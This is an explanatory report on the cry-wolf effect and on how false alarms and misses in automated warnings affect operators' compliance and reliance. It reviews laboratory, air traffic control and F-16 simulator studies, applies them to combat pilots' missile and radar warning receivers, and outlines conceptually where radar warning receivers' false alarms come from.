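Thirty-two students worked on two tasks at once, which they were told to treat as equally important. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a drifting ball near the centre of a box. In the other, they watched a gauge and pressed a key if its reading went out of range. They had to calculate the range from an ideal value and a permitted margin. If the ideal value was 5,500 and the margin 800, for example, the reading had to lie between 4,700 and 6,300. Both numbers changed at the start of each 30-second trial.

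After 20 practice trials, each student did 80 trials, and the gauge failed on half of them. A synthesised voice announced failures to three of the four groups. The researchers told students whether the aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it made. At the end of each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student's response was correct.

| | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
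|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Correct rejections | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| PPV | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | 100% | 100% | 56% |

The two faulty aids were each right on 48 of 80 trials. When the false-alarm-prone aid was silent, there was never a failure, but an alert raised the probability of a failure only from 50% to 56%. When the miss-prone aid gave an alert, there was always a failure, but silence lowered the probability of a failure only from 50% to 44%. If the theory were exactly right, the false-alarm-prone group would have lost compliance and kept full reliance, and the miss-prone group would have done the opposite.

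Compliance changed as predicted. Students with a perfect aid responded to true alerts in 0.41 seconds on average. Those with the miss-prone aid took 0.37 seconds, so its 32 misses had not made them doubt its spoken alerts. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students with no aid took on the corresponding trials.

False alarms also reduced accuracy more than misses did. The students' own d′ was 3.20 with the perfect aid, 3.03 with no aid, 2.61 with the miss-prone aid and 2.04 with the false-alarm-prone aid. The last score was reliably lower than the scores with no aid and with the miss-prone aid. How often the students agreed with their aid helps to explain this low score.

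| | Agreed with a true alert | Agreed with a correct silence | Agreed with a false alarm | Agreed with a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect aid | 96% | 93% | – | – |
| False-alarm-prone aid | 93% | 92% | 35% | – |
| Miss-prone aid | 100% | 82% | – | 5% |

Students accepted about 11 of the 32 false alarms as real failures, but overlooked fewer than two of the 32 failures that the aid missed. Watching the gauge closely let them catch these failures, but it also led them to report nonexistent ones on about seven of the 40 trials (18%) in which the miss-prone aid was correctly silent. Overall, the miss-prone group answered about 89% of trials correctly and the false-alarm-prone group about 82%.

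Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did surprisingly badly at the tracking task. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error from the start of each trial until a failure or a false alarm, a period when these students could safely have ignored the gauge. Their average error was 243, compared with 182 in the miss-prone group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did worse than the other students. Dixon and colleagues report an error of 98 for students without an aid and 131 for those with a perfect one, but say the perfect aid may have improved tracking. A higher error means worse tracking, so the two figures are probably transposed. In either order, the false-alarm-prone group tracked much worse than students with no aid.

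Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms are worse than misses because they reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduce only reliance. Each group had only eight students, and the researchers excluded one from the miss-prone group for very poor tracking. But the differences in response time are large, and the finding that misses leave compliance intact matches the eye-tracking result.

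### Distrust of silence, or preparation for the next alert

The claim that false alarms reduce reliance is based on the tracking result, which has another possible explanation. The false-alarm-prone group heard a voice alert on 72 of the 80 trials, or about once every 33 seconds. The students knew that an alert would almost certainly come within 12 seconds of the start of a trial, and that it would tell them so little that they would have to read the gauge. Anyone who worked out the new limits beforehand would have less to do when the alert came. A student could therefore look at the gauge before any alert, and let the ball drift, while still fully believing that nothing was wrong until the alert sounded.

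Dixon and colleagues repeated the analysis using only trials with neither a failure nor an alert, and found the same pattern. This result is not conclusive, because the false-alarm-prone group had only eight such trials, and for the first 12 seconds a student could not tell that one had begun.

They also consider this explanation, but doubt it because students who had previewed the gauge should have responded faster, and this group was the slowest. That objection is weak, since the same students might have been even slower without the preview. They offer two other explanations. Frequent voice alerts may have disrupted the tracking, in which case giving every group the same number of alerts would remove the effect. Or false alarms may be more noticeable than misses, because a false alarm is obvious as soon as the operator checks it, while a miss may go unnoticed for some time. People might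 then judge the system generally unreliable, without distinguishing between false alarms and misses.

In a combat aircraft, the remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If pilots are preparing for the next alert, the harm depends on how often alerts come. A missile warning system that gives one false alarm in 10 flight hours would give pilots little to prepare for, while a radar warning receiver that reacts to a friendly radar every half minute could keep drawing their eyes to the scope. Fewer alerts would solve that problem even if the same proportion were false. If pilots have come to distrust the whole system, they may need evidence that they can rely on it when it gives no warning.

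### Experiments with equally visible errors

Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, studied an automated aid for detecting targets. According to Wiczorek and colleagues, Rice and McCarley found the same asymmetry as Dixon and colleagues: false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. They suggested that false alarms have more influence because people detect them more easily. Real warning systems make both kinds of error, but Wiczorek and colleagues point out that the aids in this line of research made only one, so either the PPV or the NPV was always perfect.

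Their own experiment avoided both problems. Sixty students, in four groups, searched blurred images for a digit after a red or green cue. A cue appeared on every aided trial, so all groups had the same number of events, and students saw on the screen after every trial whether they had been right. Two groups had a PPV of 90% and an NPV of either 75% or 95%. The other two had an NPV of 90% and a PPV of either 75% or 95%.

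The researchers measured how much evidence students needed before they reported a target, first without cues and then with them. Compliance was the drop in that threshold after a red cue, and reliance was the rise after a green one. A value of zero meant the cue had no influence.

Changing the NPV had no detectable effect on compliance, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, changing the PPV did affect reliance. Students relied on the green cue when the PPV was 95% but showed no reliance on it when the PPV was 75%, even though 90% of green cues were correct in both groups. The false red cues had apparently led students in the 75% group to disregard the green ones as well.

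This is better evidence of the asymmetry than the tracking result, because neither preparation for an alert nor a difference in the number of alerts can explain it. It also counts against the simplest explanation based on visibility. But each group had only about 15 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of NPV on compliance.

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, report the same asymmetry in thresholds and response times, but not in students' ratings of their own confidence. The design matches that of the 2012 experiment so closely that the two papers probably describe the same experiment, so they are probably not independent confirmations. If people can change how they respond to a silent warning system without reporting any change in confidence, a squadron that only asks pilots how much they trust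 the warnings may overlook the change.

### Why reliance may be easier to lose

Fear of missing something might explain the asymmetry if visibility does not. A person who has become unsure of a warning system, for whatever reason, may find it safer to stop relying on its silence than to stop responding to its alerts. *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2016) tested this with 72 students and a similar image search. Students could give up two points to look at the image again before making a decision worth ten points. Half believed they were screening for cancer, and the other half believed they were sorting two types of tissue.

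In the cancer version, students with a false-alarm-prone aid often paid to check both "target" and "no target" cues. In the tissue version, students with the same aid checked much less, and the asymmetry disappeared. When an aid had equal PPV and NPV, so that both kinds of cue were right 80% of the time, students still checked the "no target" cues more often.

The results favour the explanation that people fear misses, though not decisively. Lower stakes should then have reduced checking with all three aids, but did so only with the one prone to false alarms. Students also preferred to check "no target" cues when the task was only to sort tissue images, which Wiczorek and Meyer attribute to the images, since the digit was still either present or absent. If fear of misses is the cause, distrust of alerts should spread to silence most when a miss could be fatal. This would make it a greater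 concern in combat than in a laboratory, but nobody in this experiment was in danger.

Trust may account for only part of the behaviour. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports that trust statistically explained the link between false alarms and compliance, but that the evidence was against it explaining the link between misses and reliance. Someone who keeps watching a gauge because the aid misses failures may simply be doing what the task requires. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) still describe it as unclear whether the asymmetry is due to the visibility of the errors or to people's trust, and they used a simulated drone collision-avoidance task to investigate.

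### When the asymmetry does not appear

McCarley worked on two of the studies that found the asymmetry, and later on one that did not. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) had people search simulated baggage images for targets, alone or with an aid prone to either false alarms or misses. People reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, which fits the idea that false alarms slow compliance. But neither response times nor accuracy showed that false alarms were more harmful overall than misses.

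*A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) also found no cry-wolf effect. Sixty students earned points by following a moving box with a mouse. They could earn more by switching to a hidden window when a cart there was full, and an alert sounded a tone when it detected a full cart. Four versions of the alert had the same sensitivity, a d′ of 2.32, but different thresholds. The strictest detected 67% of full carts and gave false alarms for 3% of carts that were not full, while the most lenient detected 91% and gave false alarms for 15%.

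Students answered between 94% and 99% of alerts in every group, and the groups did not differ reliably in how often they checked the cart without an alert. Zuniga and colleagues explain that checking had very little downside, so students had no reason to stop. They add that students were not told about the carts the alert missed. In every group, more than half of the alerts were correct, so the experiment does not cover the very low predictive values that are likely when threats are rare.

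How disruptive a response is could strongly affect whether pilots comply with a warning. A glance at the RWR scope takes a moment, whereas a hard defensive turn may ruin an attack. Pilots whose system often gives false alarms might therefore keep glancing at the scope long after they have become reluctant to turn. Someone who recorded only whether the pilot looked would find full compliance despite that reluctance.

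Studies of drivers also give mixed results. Participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored both highly reliable and less reliable warning sounds. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally at different false alarm rates, and one in which false alarms had an advantage over perfect alarms. Drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system suffered less when it later missed a hazard. Reduced reliance can protect an operator who can see the hazard directly. A pilot can benefit in the same way only if looking outside has a reasonable chance of revealing the missile.

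### Errors that people can see for themselves

Most of these experiments used difficult images or gauges, so people often could not tell at once that the aid was wrong. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) studied errors on easy tasks. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports their finding that people distrust a detector and underestimate its reliability when it fails on images that look easy to them. Misses and false alarms on easy tasks reduced trust by similar amounts. This suggests that false alarms may have seemed worse in other experiments partly because people had not noticed the misses.

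Müller looked more closely at misses. In the first of three experiments, 33 people watched image sequences taken from the front of a train. Red patches, which Müller had placed by hand, marked everyone an AI had supposedly detected. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. On average, they gave it 95 when it had marked everybody, 66 when it had missed people who were relatively hard to see, and 54 when it had missed people in plain view. Even when the missed people were hardest to see, the AI scored only about 70, so participants gave it limited credit for the difficulty of the task.

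Danger affected the ratings more than anything else. When the missed person was relatively hard to see, the average rating was 36 if that person was on the tracks close to the train, and 82 if they were far away and clear of the tracks. Participants rated the AI this way even though Müller had told them that it could not judge danger and was designed only to detect people.

Participants in this experiment rated an AI but did not work with it, and Müller warns that ratings and performance can diverge. Still, the result suggests how a pilot might judge a threat warning. A crew who see a heat-seeking missile pass close by without a warning from the RWR may lose confidence in the RWR, although it cannot detect such a missile. They may forgive an undetected launch on the horizon much more easily, even if it reveals a worse fault in the MWS. A few memorable misses could therefore affect trust more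 than their number justifies.

### Whether false alarms are worse than misses

How harmful misses are depends on what counts as harm. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students could detect failures themselves by reading the gauge, and they caught 95% of the failures that the miss-prone aid had missed. Most of the harm from misses was therefore the effort of watching the gauge. A pilot usually has no other source of information about a missile approaching from behind and below, so a miss means the missile arrives without warning.

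The experiments support the narrower claim that false alarms disrupt the use of an aid at least as much as misses do, and often more, when the aid makes many errors and people can check the facts themselves. That is a reason to count the operator's response as part of the harm of a false alarm when setting a threshold, but it does not justify accepting more undetected missiles merely to keep the pilot's trust.

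The evidence for some individual effects is stronger. False alarms slowed responses to true alerts in both the drone and the gauge experiments, though not when checking took almost no effort. Misses drew attention away from other work but did not change how quickly operators responded to alerts. It is less certain that false alarms also undermine reliance. One experiment with well-matched errors found that they did, but a later attempt to replicate a general asymmetry failed.

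The table applies these findings to aircrew. The participants were mostly students, and none flew a combat aircraft, so the signs in the last column are inferences to check in a simulator. An observer should compare the same pilot before and after a change in the warning system, because high workload can also delay a response or degrade other tasks.

| Error | Expected behaviour | Sign that an observer would notice |
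|---|---|---|
| Many false alarms, few misses | Compliance falls. The pilot checks alerts before acting, or stops acting on them. | The gap between the tone and the first control movement grows, and the pilot looks at the scope or outside before turning. Some true alerts in the simulator get no response. |
| False alarms so frequent that another always seems imminent | The pilot prepares for the next alert, and other tasks suffer even in silence. | The pilot keeps glancing at the warning display when nothing has sounded. Radar work and formation flying improve as soon as alerts become less frequent. |
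| Enough false alarms to discredit the whole system | Reliance falls along with compliance, probably most when the danger seems high. | The pilot responds slowly to the tone and also searches outside during silence, and continues to do so after alerts become less frequent. |
| Many misses, few false alarms | Reliance falls, but compliance remains high. | The pilot turns as soon as the tone sounds. In silence the pilot looks outside more, does other tasks less well, and sometimes calls out missiles that are not there. |
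| An obvious error of either kind, especially a dangerous miss | Trust falls sharply after one or a few events. | In the debriefing the pilot judges the system by that event, and may blame it for missing a threat that it cannot detect. |
| Misses that nobody notices | Reliance stays high although the NPV has fallen. | The pilot works calmly on other tasks and reports no problem. Only recordings or test launches reveal the misses. |

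## Judging whether pilots will stop responding to alarms

The closest evidence on combat pilots comes from a 1998 study of US Air Force F-16 pilots under simulated missile attack. Deborah Cafarelli, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), conducted it with her supervisor, John Hansman. The Air Force office in charge of the Common Missile Warning System paid for the work. MIT put the report online in 2010.

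### F-16 pilots under simulated attack

Cafarelli and Hansman had pilots fly combat and non-combat missions in a high-fidelity simulator. The aircraft had a missile warning sensor with two levels of automation, and the researchers tested it at three false alarm rates. As false alarms became more frequent, the pilots trusted the sensor less and preferred the lower level of automation. Yet even pilots who expressed little trust preferred some automation to switching the sensor off. The researchers attribute this to the balance of benefits and drawbacks, and to the extreme difficulty and danger of the task.

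Neither pilots' stated trust in their warning system nor whether it is switched on predicts how quickly they will turn when the tone sounds. A commander may wrongly conclude that pilots have stopped using the system after asking only whether they trust it, or that nothing is wrong after checking only that it is on.

In the simulator, reactions slowed as the false alarm rate rose, but further increases seemed to have less effect when the rate was already high. If the same is true in service, the first increases slow reactions the most, and halving a very high rate may barely improve them. However, the simulator tested only three rates, which is too few to establish this pattern. Average reaction time can also level off because pilots who ignore an alert have no reaction time to record, so the average excludes the worst cases.

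More missiles hit the aircraft as false alarms increased, and fewer hit when pilots used the higher level of automation. False alarms may therefore have harmed the pilots in two ways, by slowing their reactions and by making them prefer the lower level of automation. If most of the harm came from slow reactions, pilots need fewer false alarms or more practice in responding at once. If most of it came from using the lower level, ordering pilots to keep the higher level on might prevent many of the extra hits with the same sensor. To separate the two effects, researchers have to compare pilots who use the same level of automation but get false alarms at different rates.

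In a simulator, researchers can change the false alarm rate while keeping the missions the same, and count missile hits without endangering anyone. The study is therefore good evidence that false alarms can slow trained fighter pilots and get more of them shot down. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in service. Fighter pilots are hard to recruit, so studies like this are usually small, and a few slow reactions can shift the average.

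Simulated sorties also contain far more missiles than most real sorties, because researchers need attacks to measure how pilots respond. Suppose a simulated sortie has four missiles and 12 false alarms an hour. One alert in four is true, compared with about one in 210 in the quiet theatre of the earlier example. Even a simulator's worst setting may therefore give pilots warnings that are true more often than those they hear in service. Months of false alarms without a single missile could make pilots less responsive than any simulator session does. But real danger might keep them responding to alerts they would ignore in a simulator.

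### How people respond when many alarms are false

Researchers usually trace the cry-wolf effect to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote about false alarms in the early 1980s. Later experiments measured how the effect depends on the proportion of alarms that are correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV).

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) gave people a tracking task with occasional warnings, and used bonuses and penalties to encourage both accurate tracking and fast responses. People responded quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low values, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. Most responses were fast at a PPV of 39% or more, and most were slow at 25%.

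Because the reaction times fall into two clusters, their average can be misleading. If a pilot reacts to half the alerts in one second and to the other half in seven, the average is four seconds, although the pilot never takes four seconds. When a missile is fired from three kilometres away, a one-second reaction leaves most of the flight time for defence, while a seven-second reaction leaves almost none.

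In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied whether people responded to alarms at all. They gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with coloured lights and alarm sounds from civilian cockpits. Either 25, 50 or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or to none.

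Matching, which means responding to the same share of alarms as are true, works badly for anyone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones, though it may feel like a sensible compromise. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time.

With missile alerts, the loss could be very large. In the earlier example of a detector with a d′ of 3, the lowest-cost threshold detected 98 of 100 missiles, but only about one alert in 18 was true. A pilot who matched that rate by acting on 5.5% of alerts would defend against about five of the 98 missiles. The total cost would be about 47,400, compared with 2,700 for a pilot who acts on every alert and 50,000 for one with no warning system.

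### Averages that conceal individual pilots

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that a group can appear to match probabilities when many of its members do not. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students did mental arithmetic while controlling the quality of containers in a simulated chemical plant. A red light marked containers that the alarm system judged faulty, and the students had five seconds to send each one back or let it pass. They could not check whether the alarm was right.

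In all five groups the alarm system detected 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Only the base rate differed, ranging from about 5% faulty containers to about 82%, which gave PPVs from 10% to 90%. This is much like moving the same MWS from a quiet theatre to a very dangerous one. The students knew how reliable the alarms were because they had practised with them for 100 trials and then seen the exact figures.

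By the second half of the session, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% of them were true, and to almost all when 70% or 90% were true. Individual students behaved very differently, even though the 16% average resembles matching. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to only some, and three responded to nearly all. The students who responded to only some alarms tended to respond more often than matching would predict. When half the alarms were true, for example, they responded to 66% on average.

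If a squadron responds to half of its simulated missile alerts, every pilot might be ignoring half of the alerts, or some pilots might always respond while others never do. In the second case, the squadron needs to retrain the pilots who never respond, and it can identify them only from records for each pilot.

Several of the experiments on compliance and reliance found signs that false alarms made people rely less on an alarm's silence. Manzey and colleagues found no sign of this, but they had not designed their experiments to detect it.

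### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

The students who ignored most alarms may have been acting sensibly. They lost two points for each wrong decision, whether they let a faulty container pass or sent back a good one. When the penalties are equal and there is no way to check the alarms, ignoring every alarm earns the most points if fewer than half are true. Getty and colleagues also concluded that their participants' strategies were close to the best available for the payments on offer. In both experiments, much of the cry-wolf effect was a reasonable adaptation to the rewards.

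A pilot faces different penalties. Let *r* be the number of times worse it is to ignore a true alert than to respond to a false one. If the pilot cannot check, responding is worthwhile whenever

PPV > 1 / (1 + *r*)

If ignoring a true alert is as bad as responding to a false one, *r* is 1 and responding does less expected harm only when the PPV exceeds 50%. If ignoring a true alert is 50 times as bad, the PPV has to exceed about 2%, and if it is 500 times as bad, about 0.2%. The PPV in the quiet theatre was about 0.5%. A pilot there who would use up only a few flares by responding should probably respond to every alert. A pilot who would have to abandon an attack, at a ratio of 50 to 1, would do less expected harm by ignoring the alerts.

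The range of 25 to 39%, in which Getty and colleagues' participants changed their behaviour, reflects the payments in one experiment and should not be treated as a requirement for missile warnings. Before a squadron can judge whether its pilots are ignoring too many alerts, it has to decide what response it wants and how much harm that response does when there is no missile.

People do not follow such calculations perfectly. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to invalid warnings and had particular difficulty ignoring a warning when it was integrated with the reading it referred to. A false symbol among genuine ones on the RWR scope may similarly be harder to dismiss than a false tone or a separate warning light.

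### When the operator can check

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check each alarm against a display that was always right. Each check took about eight seconds, and the students could not do their arithmetic during that time. The researchers expected students to stop checking when nearly all the alarms were false, because the result would rarely surprise them.

Instead, checking was the students' most common response to an alarm at every PPV from 10% to 70%. In the two groups with the lowest PPVs, no student ignored 90% or more of the alarms, although ignoring alarms at low PPVs had been common in the first experiment.

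Students with the least reliable alarms even made the best decisions about them. Students were right about 98% of alarms when the PPV was 10%, but only 82% when it was 70%, because those with more reliable alarms often acted without checking. But checking took time from their other work. Students in the groups with PPVs of 50% or less completed about 61 arithmetic orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

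In the third experiment, checking an alarm took longer, about 14 seconds. The 60 students checked slightly less often, but only three ignored more than 80% of alarms. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had the shorter check and an extra task, exchanging coolant between tanks by opening and closing valves in the right order. When only 10% of alarms were true, students ignored most of them, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. The group whose alarms were true 30% of the time still checked most of them. The extra workload therefore brought back part of the cry-wolf effect, which the longer check alone had barely done.

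The students also treated the two mistakes differently, although both lost the same number of points. They often accepted a one-in-ten risk of sending back a good container when 90% of alarms were true, but when 90% were false, they usually checked rather than accept the same risk of letting a faulty one through. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may have thought a miss was more serious in a chemical plant, or may feel worse about ignoring a correct alarm than about obeying a wrong one. A pilot with either tendency would try to confirm a doubtful missile alert rather than dismiss it, but might not have time.

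An eight-second check lasts longer than the flight of a shoulder-launched missile from three kilometres away. A pilot who hears a missile alert is therefore much like the students in the first experiment, who could not check at all. If the alert comes during an attack, the pilot's workload is probably high too. When a search radar stays on the scope for minutes, the pilot's situation is more like that in the second experiment, at least until the pilot becomes busy. The same pilot might examine every radar symbol carefully and still ignore missile alerts, so careful use of the RWR is poor evidence that a pilot will respond to the MWS.

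Manzey and colleagues recommend clear and binding orders to respond to every alarm in dangerous settings where most alarms are false and operators cannot check them. Airline pilots already have such orders for collision-avoidance warnings. An order removes the temptation to respond only about as often as alarms are true, and instructors can drill the response until pilots no longer have to decide. But such an order makes sense only if a needless response does little harm. A rule requiring a hard turn and the release of all bombs at every missile tone would end many sorties needlessly, and pilots would soon have good reason to break it.

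### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

The best evidence that professionals can keep responding despite many false alerts comes from air traffic controllers. Their computers give a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) noted in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* that the cry-wolf effect had been partly blamed for some aircraft collisions, and investigated whether the high rate of false conflict alerts was causing it among controllers.

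The researchers examined radar tracks around 497 alerts from real operations to see whether each alert was true and whether an aircraft then changed course. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reports that 47% of the alerts were false. At facilities with a larger share of false alerts, true alerts did not go unanswered more often, responses were no slower, and aircraft did not come too close to each other more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

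This result is compatible with the laboratory evidence. More than half the alerts were true, well above the level at which Getty and colleagues' participants became slow to respond, and the controllers could see both aircraft on radar. The early responses also suggest that many controllers did not need the alert. The study therefore gives little indication of how they would respond to an alert about a conflict they had not noticed, as a pilot must when a missile approaches from behind. Facilities may differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts, and these differences could have hidden a modest cry-wolf effect.

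Estimates of how many air traffic control alerts are unnecessary vary with the definition. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between airports were nuisance alerts, along with 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. This method can count a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored as one that needed no action. A squadron that estimated its false alarms from the alerts its pilots ignored would make the same mistake, and its count would rise as pilots responded to fewer alerts.

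Some controllers work with far less credible alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a system in West Africa over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. Only about 0.6% were true, close to the PPV of missile alerts in the quiet theatre.

In a passage on *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), the paper also warns that if a frequently false alert sounds the same as other alarms, operators might come to disregard them all. The count of false alerts does not establish that controllers had stopped responding, but the risk is a good reason to give missile alerts their own sound. If the MWS shared a tone with an RWR that often reacted to friendly radars, pilots could learn to ignore missile warnings too.

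### Cockpit traffic alerts

Wickens and Colcombe found that more false alarms can reduce compliance and still improve overall performance, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). In their experiment, student pilots kept a cursor inside a target, as a substitute for flying, while watching a display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and an imperfect alert pointed out likely conflicts.

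The first experiment set the alert to give equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and the second lowered its threshold.

| For every 80 aircraft, with the simple yes-or-no alert | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 36 | 42 |
| Conflicts missed | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Share of alerts that were true | 78% | 72% |

With more false alarms, the pilots complied less with the alert, but they tracked better and judged conflicts more accurately. Fewer misses probably let them spend less time watching the traffic display. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that the higher false alarm rate was justified because misses appeared to be harmful.

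The result is good evidence that a loss of compliance does not always reduce safety. It gives much less support for accepting a high false alarm rate in a missile warning system. Even the second alert was true 72% of the time, because more than half the aircraft were on course for a conflict. The pilots could also check the traffic display, and waiting could make their response more accurate because it is easier to predict where two aircraft will pass as they get closer. A pilot who waits to respond to a missile may also become more certain, but has less time to defend against it.

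### Why missile alerts are a difficult case

A crew under missile attack lacks several conditions that help controllers and student pilots. The last row of the table is an inference from the experiments.

| | Conflict alert for a controller | Search radar on the RWR scope | Missile alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other information | A radar display with both aircraft | The briefed map and reports from wingmen | A look outside, which seldom settles the question |
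| Time to check | Often enough to act before the alert | Often minutes | About seven seconds from three kilometres, less from closer |
| Harm from a needless response | A course change | A closer look or a small change of route | Flares, height and speed, and perhaps the attack |
| Likely cry-wolf effect | Weak | Weak until workload rises | Strong where false alarms are common, unless drill or standing orders prevent it |

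High stakes are hard to place in the table because they can be a reason to respond or not to respond. Fear of being hit gives pilots a reason to respond to very doubtful alerts, and may explain why the F-16 pilots kept some automation on. But a needless response in combat can do serious harm. The F-16 pilots responded more slowly even though the simulated missiles could hit them, so danger alone evidently does not prevent the cry-wolf effect.

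People may also tolerate false alarms whose cause they understand. When two aircraft converge and then pass just outside the permitted distance, a controller can see why the alert sounded. A pilot who hears a missile tone over empty sea can't see what caused it. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by comparing understandable and puzzling false alarms at the same PPV.

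Knowing what causes a false alarm could also make pilots too confident. If a briefing tells them that a refinery sets off the MWS, they may stay calm and keep trusting the system elsewhere. But they may also dismiss the alert when someone fires a missile from beside the refinery.

Drivers in the 2026 study of hazard warnings ignored the reliable sounds as well as the unreliable ones, so false alarms can't have been the main reason. If a squadron's pilots ignore a new system from the first day, the problem may also be how the warning sounds, how the pilots were trained or how useful the system is, and reducing false alarms would not necessarily help.

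### Signs that a squadron's response is decaying

False alerts are useful for measuring how pilots respond, because a pilot usually cannot tell them from true ones when the tone sounds. If the aircraft records both alerts and control movements, analysts can measure how long a pilot takes to respond on every sortie and compare that pilot's delays from month to month. They should look at the spread of delays as well as the average, because the first change may be a growing number of very slow responses or of alerts with no response.

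Pilots may also respond later because they are busy or have learned where false alarms occur, so the comparison should use similar phases of flight in similar areas. An instructor can also add an unannounced missile to a simulator sortie that has contained only false alarms. If the pilot responds slowly to the missile, learning to recognise the false alarms has not kept the pilot quick to respond to real missiles.

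Another sign is that pilots wait for a second cue before responding to the missile tone, such as a radar indication on the RWR, a wingman calling out a smoke trail or a repeat of the tone. An instructor can test for this by presenting the missile alert sometimes alone and sometimes with a radar indication. Pilots who respond promptly only to the combination are in particular danger from heat-seeking missiles, which the RWR cannot detect.

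Pilots may also turn the volume down. This is easy to see in a cockpit check and may come before any measurable change in reaction time. Pilots may have a good reason, because a sound can pull attention away from flying. Wickens and Colcombe found some evidence of this distraction as false alarms became more frequent. But a quieter tone is also easier to miss when the threat is real, and if one control sets the volume for several warnings, turning it down quiets them all. The squadron should ask which warning the pilot wanted to silence before ordering everyone to turn the volume back up.

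Switching off automatic modes is the sign with the most direct support from combat pilots, since the F-16 pilots in the simulator preferred less automation as false alarms increased. Ground crews can record the settings before take-off and after landing. A pilot who changes from automatic to manual release of flares may be trying to save them for a real missile, which is reasonable if false alarms keep emptying the dispensers. But the pilot then has to respond in time to every true alert, and the false alarms that led to the change also slow responses. If pilots start to switch the whole system off, their reliance on it has fallen further than that of the F-16 pilots.

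## Finding the sources of error in a radar warning receiver

A squadron whose pilots have begun to ignore radar warnings needs to know what causes the false ones before it can reduce them. The radar warning receiver (RWR) can make errors when it sorts pulses, matches them with its threat library or infers what a radar is doing, and some signals never reach its processor.

### Signals that overlap

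An RWR can measure a pulse properly only if no other pulse arrives at the same moment. As an invented example, suppose the radars in view send 100,000 pulses a second, each lasting a millionth of a second. If the pulses arrive at random, about 18% of them overlap with another, compared with about 2% at 10,000 pulses a second. The receiver may record two overlapping pulses as one pulse with the wrong width or frequency, or lose the weaker one.

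Lost pulses make a radar's repetition interval look longer than it is, so the processor may find no match in the library and miss the threat. Sorting errors can also cause false alarms. If two search radars in the same direction each send 1,000 pulses a second on nearly the same frequency, the processor may take them for one radar sending 2,000. Because a faster rate often means that a radar has begun to track, the scope may show a tracking radar that does not exist. The processor can reduce such errors by waiting for more pulses, but this delays the warning.

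Some radars transmit for so much of the time that they hide others. *The Radar Warning Story*, a company history by the manufacturer Litton Applied Technology, lists this among the problems that the company's newer receivers address. It also explains that receivers typically monitored one frequency band at a time and needed three or four turns to cover the whole range. During each turn, they could not detect radars in the other bands.

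### Radars that look alike

Radars that do the same job tend to resemble each other because the atmosphere, the available electronics and the required range limit the designer's choices. Some are also based on the same earlier design. Nalty's *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official US Air Force history, traces the Fire Can radar that aimed North Vietnam's anti-aircraft guns to a Soviet set based on an American design from the Second World War.

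The receiver has to distinguish friendly, neutral and enemy signals, as FAS notes. Neutral signals include those from airliners' weather radars and ships' navigation radars. If such a signal falls within the library's range of values for a hostile radar, the crew gets a false alarm.

Sometimes both sides own the same equipment. Litton's history lists the American-designed Improved Hawk missile and the European Roland and Crotale among the threats that coalition aircraft faced over Iraq in 1991. Even if an RWR correctly identified a Hawk radar, the crew could not tell from its type alone who was operating it. They would need other information, such as the briefed positions of friendly batteries.

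### A beam meant for another aircraft

A radar beam one degree wide is more than 500 metres across at 30 kilometres. If the radar tracks one of two aircraft flying close together, both may receive a steady signal and their crews may get a tracking warning. A radar also leaks weaker energy outside its main beam, which an RWR can sometimes detect.

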